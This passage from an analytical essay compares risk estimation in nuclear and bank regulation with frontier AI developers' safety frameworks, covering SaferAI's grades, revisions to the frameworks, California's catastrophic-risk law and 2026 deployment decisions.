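Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk.

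This was not a prediction, because Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team had studied, and any long list of scenarios will contain something like the next accident. The team's total estimate was one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. US plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt by then. A single accident can't show whether the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low.

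The study's account of what caused the risk was more useful, but the commission had been slow to act on it. The Lewis group had complained that the commission's priorities did not properly reflect the findings on small leaks and human error. Use of the method spread after the accident. In 1988 the commission asked operators to search each of their plants for weak points, and they generally used the same kind of analysis. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such analysis more widely, to supplement rather than replace its engineering rules.

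### Why regulators gave up on banks' own models

Banking regulators tried setting a fixed limit while leaving banks largely free to choose how to measure their risk. In 2004 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on rules that let a bank use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as those from fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence, and a national supervisor had to approve the model.

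A loss that a bank exceeds only once in 1,000 years is very hard to estimate from the five years of internal records that the rules required. Banks supplemented these records with other banks' losses and experts' scenarios, but the estimate still depended heavily on which distribution they chose. In the earlier example of malpractice claims, two distributions with the same mean and median put the one-in-1,000 claim at $5.2 million and $10 million. Two banks could choose different distributions in good faith and report very different capital needs, and each had a financial reason to prefer the lower figure.

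The committee proposed withdrawing the approach in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. Its reasons were that the models were complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too widely for their results to be comparable. It said this variation had made capital requirements more erratic and eroded confidence in banks' reported capital ratios.

The replacement prescribes the arithmetic for larger banks:

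capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (15L/B)^0.8)

B grows with the size of the bank's business, and L is the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. If B is €270 million and L is €18 million, the second factor is 1 and the bank needs €270 million. If its average losses doubled, it would need about €335 million. National supervisors may set the second factor to 1 for every bank, so that past losses make no difference.

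Anyone with the inputs can check this result, but it is little help in deciding what the bank should fix. If a bank installed an AI system that could fail at all its branches at once, it would not have to hold extra capital for that danger under the formula until the losses had happened.

The nuclear and banking regulators used their risk estimates for different purposes. Reactor engineers could check the components of an analysis against records of how often valves and pumps fail, then repair the weakest one, so the work was useful even if the total was wrong. For a bank, the total determined the decision. An AI developer that uses a risk estimate to justify a release is in much the same position as the bank, but has less data. An error in the total matters less if the developer uses the estimate to decide which safeguard to build next.

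### Grading the developers' frameworks

SaferAI's grading of frontier safety frameworks, first published in December 2025, covers 12 companies. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company did not mention the subject, and 100% means it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. The table shows two of the four equally weighted groups of criteria.

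| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
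| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| *Best score on every criterion* | *54%* | *39%* | *75%* |

These composite scores are averages of verbal grades that the researchers converted to percentages, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful. SaferAI designed the scoring standard and also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding.

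The last row is more informative because it doesn't depend on an ideal that no company has met. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can imitate the risk officers and auditors that other industries have long had. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well.

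The findings on risk tolerance do not depend on how the criteria are weighted. None of the 12 companies stated both a size of harm and the highest probability of it that they would accept. SaferAI's example of a complete statement is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The hospital board's hypothetical limit of a 0.5% chance of losing more than $20 million is more complete than any in the 12 frameworks. For setting a tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and all the others scored below 10%.

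Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, but they mostly described a procedure without saying how much risk would be too much.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were still grading them, so the scores above reflect those changes. Anthropic and Meta published new versions in 2026, too late to be included in the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, covers versions published up to June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

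| Company | Revision | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | August 2025 | Replaced "would" with "may" in many places, and dropped a commitment to outside tests of its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Removed a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous capability, and allowed itself to take account of competitors |
| Anthropic | Version 3, February 2026 | Removed its commitment to pause on its own, and published its reasons |
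| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Covered loss of control and used benchmark scores in its cyber threshold, though a reviewer criticised undisclosed thresholds |

A company may weaken a promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed, and it may do more in private than it says in public. Readers can judge this only if the company explains the change, as Anthropic did. Still, xAI and Google DeepMind both made their wording less specific, while a prescriptive system would have required them to make it more specific. The institute's reviewers also thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

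### Designs in between

A framework can become more specific without setting a limit. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adds guidance for model developers to NIST's text. It lists nine high-priority steps as a minimum, all of which developers should check before any major go/no-go decision.

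The steps give a developer more to do than NIST's wording does. Under Map 5.1, NIST refers to the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, while the Berkeley researchers tell developers to look for particular dangers, such as errors that occur in many high-stakes settings at once, as when one model fails at ten hospitals. They also assign responsibility for a task to whichever organisation in the supply chain has much better information or ability to act. For the triage assistant, the vendor would probably be responsible for testing each update and the hospital group for auditing missed emergencies.

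The profile adds less on risk tolerance. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and the example they give is NIST's own sentence about stopping when catastrophic risks are present. A developer could complete all nine steps and still choose a tolerance that its new model happens to meet.

Some US states set a severity threshold for catastrophic AI risk but no probability threshold. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to be "material". New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to the Future of Life Institute.

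California also requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The threat of fines makes the promises in a framework more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that writes "we may test" is much harder to fine than one that writes "we will test".

Some developers have responded by writing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The document says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 500 people would therefore be catastrophic under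 the California law but not under OpenAI's own definition. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document with the lower legal threshold.

A better compromise would prescribe the limit, the confidence level and who checks the result, but let the organisation build its own model. If the regulator in the opening example required the 95% upper bound, the hospital group could no longer pass by reporting an average. It could still choose scenarios that suited its sites, and it would gain by collecting better data, which would narrow the range. But the banks also had a fixed limit, a fixed confidence level and a supervisor, so the compromise is likely to work only where people can test the important inputs, such as the number of attempted break-ins. For harms without precedent, two groups could follow the rule carefully and still disagree enormously about the risk.

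### Decisions and paperwork

SaferAI graded documents, which companies may not follow. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a published account of a model and its tests. An audit may also fail to show whether a decision was sound. Anthropic's framework provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm every step without judging whether the model was safe enough to release.

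Developers stopped or changed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which is more than a company would accept just to complete its paperwork.

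According to Constantin, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer has good reason to revise its rules when a new model reveals gaps in them, but that is also when it has the strongest incentive to loosen them, so outsiders need to see what changed and why.

The power to stop a release mostly lies with the people who would benefit from it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions and the board can reverse them. The institute's reviewers found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and found no defined decision-making authority at xAI.

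Governments can also intervene without a risk framework. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security and acting under export-control rules. The order was a binding decision by an outside body, but other developers had no published limit they could have used to predict whether their own models would also be suspended.

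The evidence is even thinner for NIST's framework. No published study appears to compare deployment decisions at organisations that use it with those at similar organisations that don't. The Berkeley team applied its own profile retrospectively to existing models, which can show whether the guidance is usable but not whether following it would have changed a developer's decision.

Researchers could learn more by asking organisations which systems they rejected, delayed or changed after an assessment, and what they had planned to do before it. In the invented case, the hospital's manager would have deployed the assistant on expected savings alone, but the board's limit led the group to add the approval step. If a real hospital group had assessed fifty systems and never changed a plan, its files would look the same whether it had chosen fifty safe products or written the assessments after making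 up its mind.
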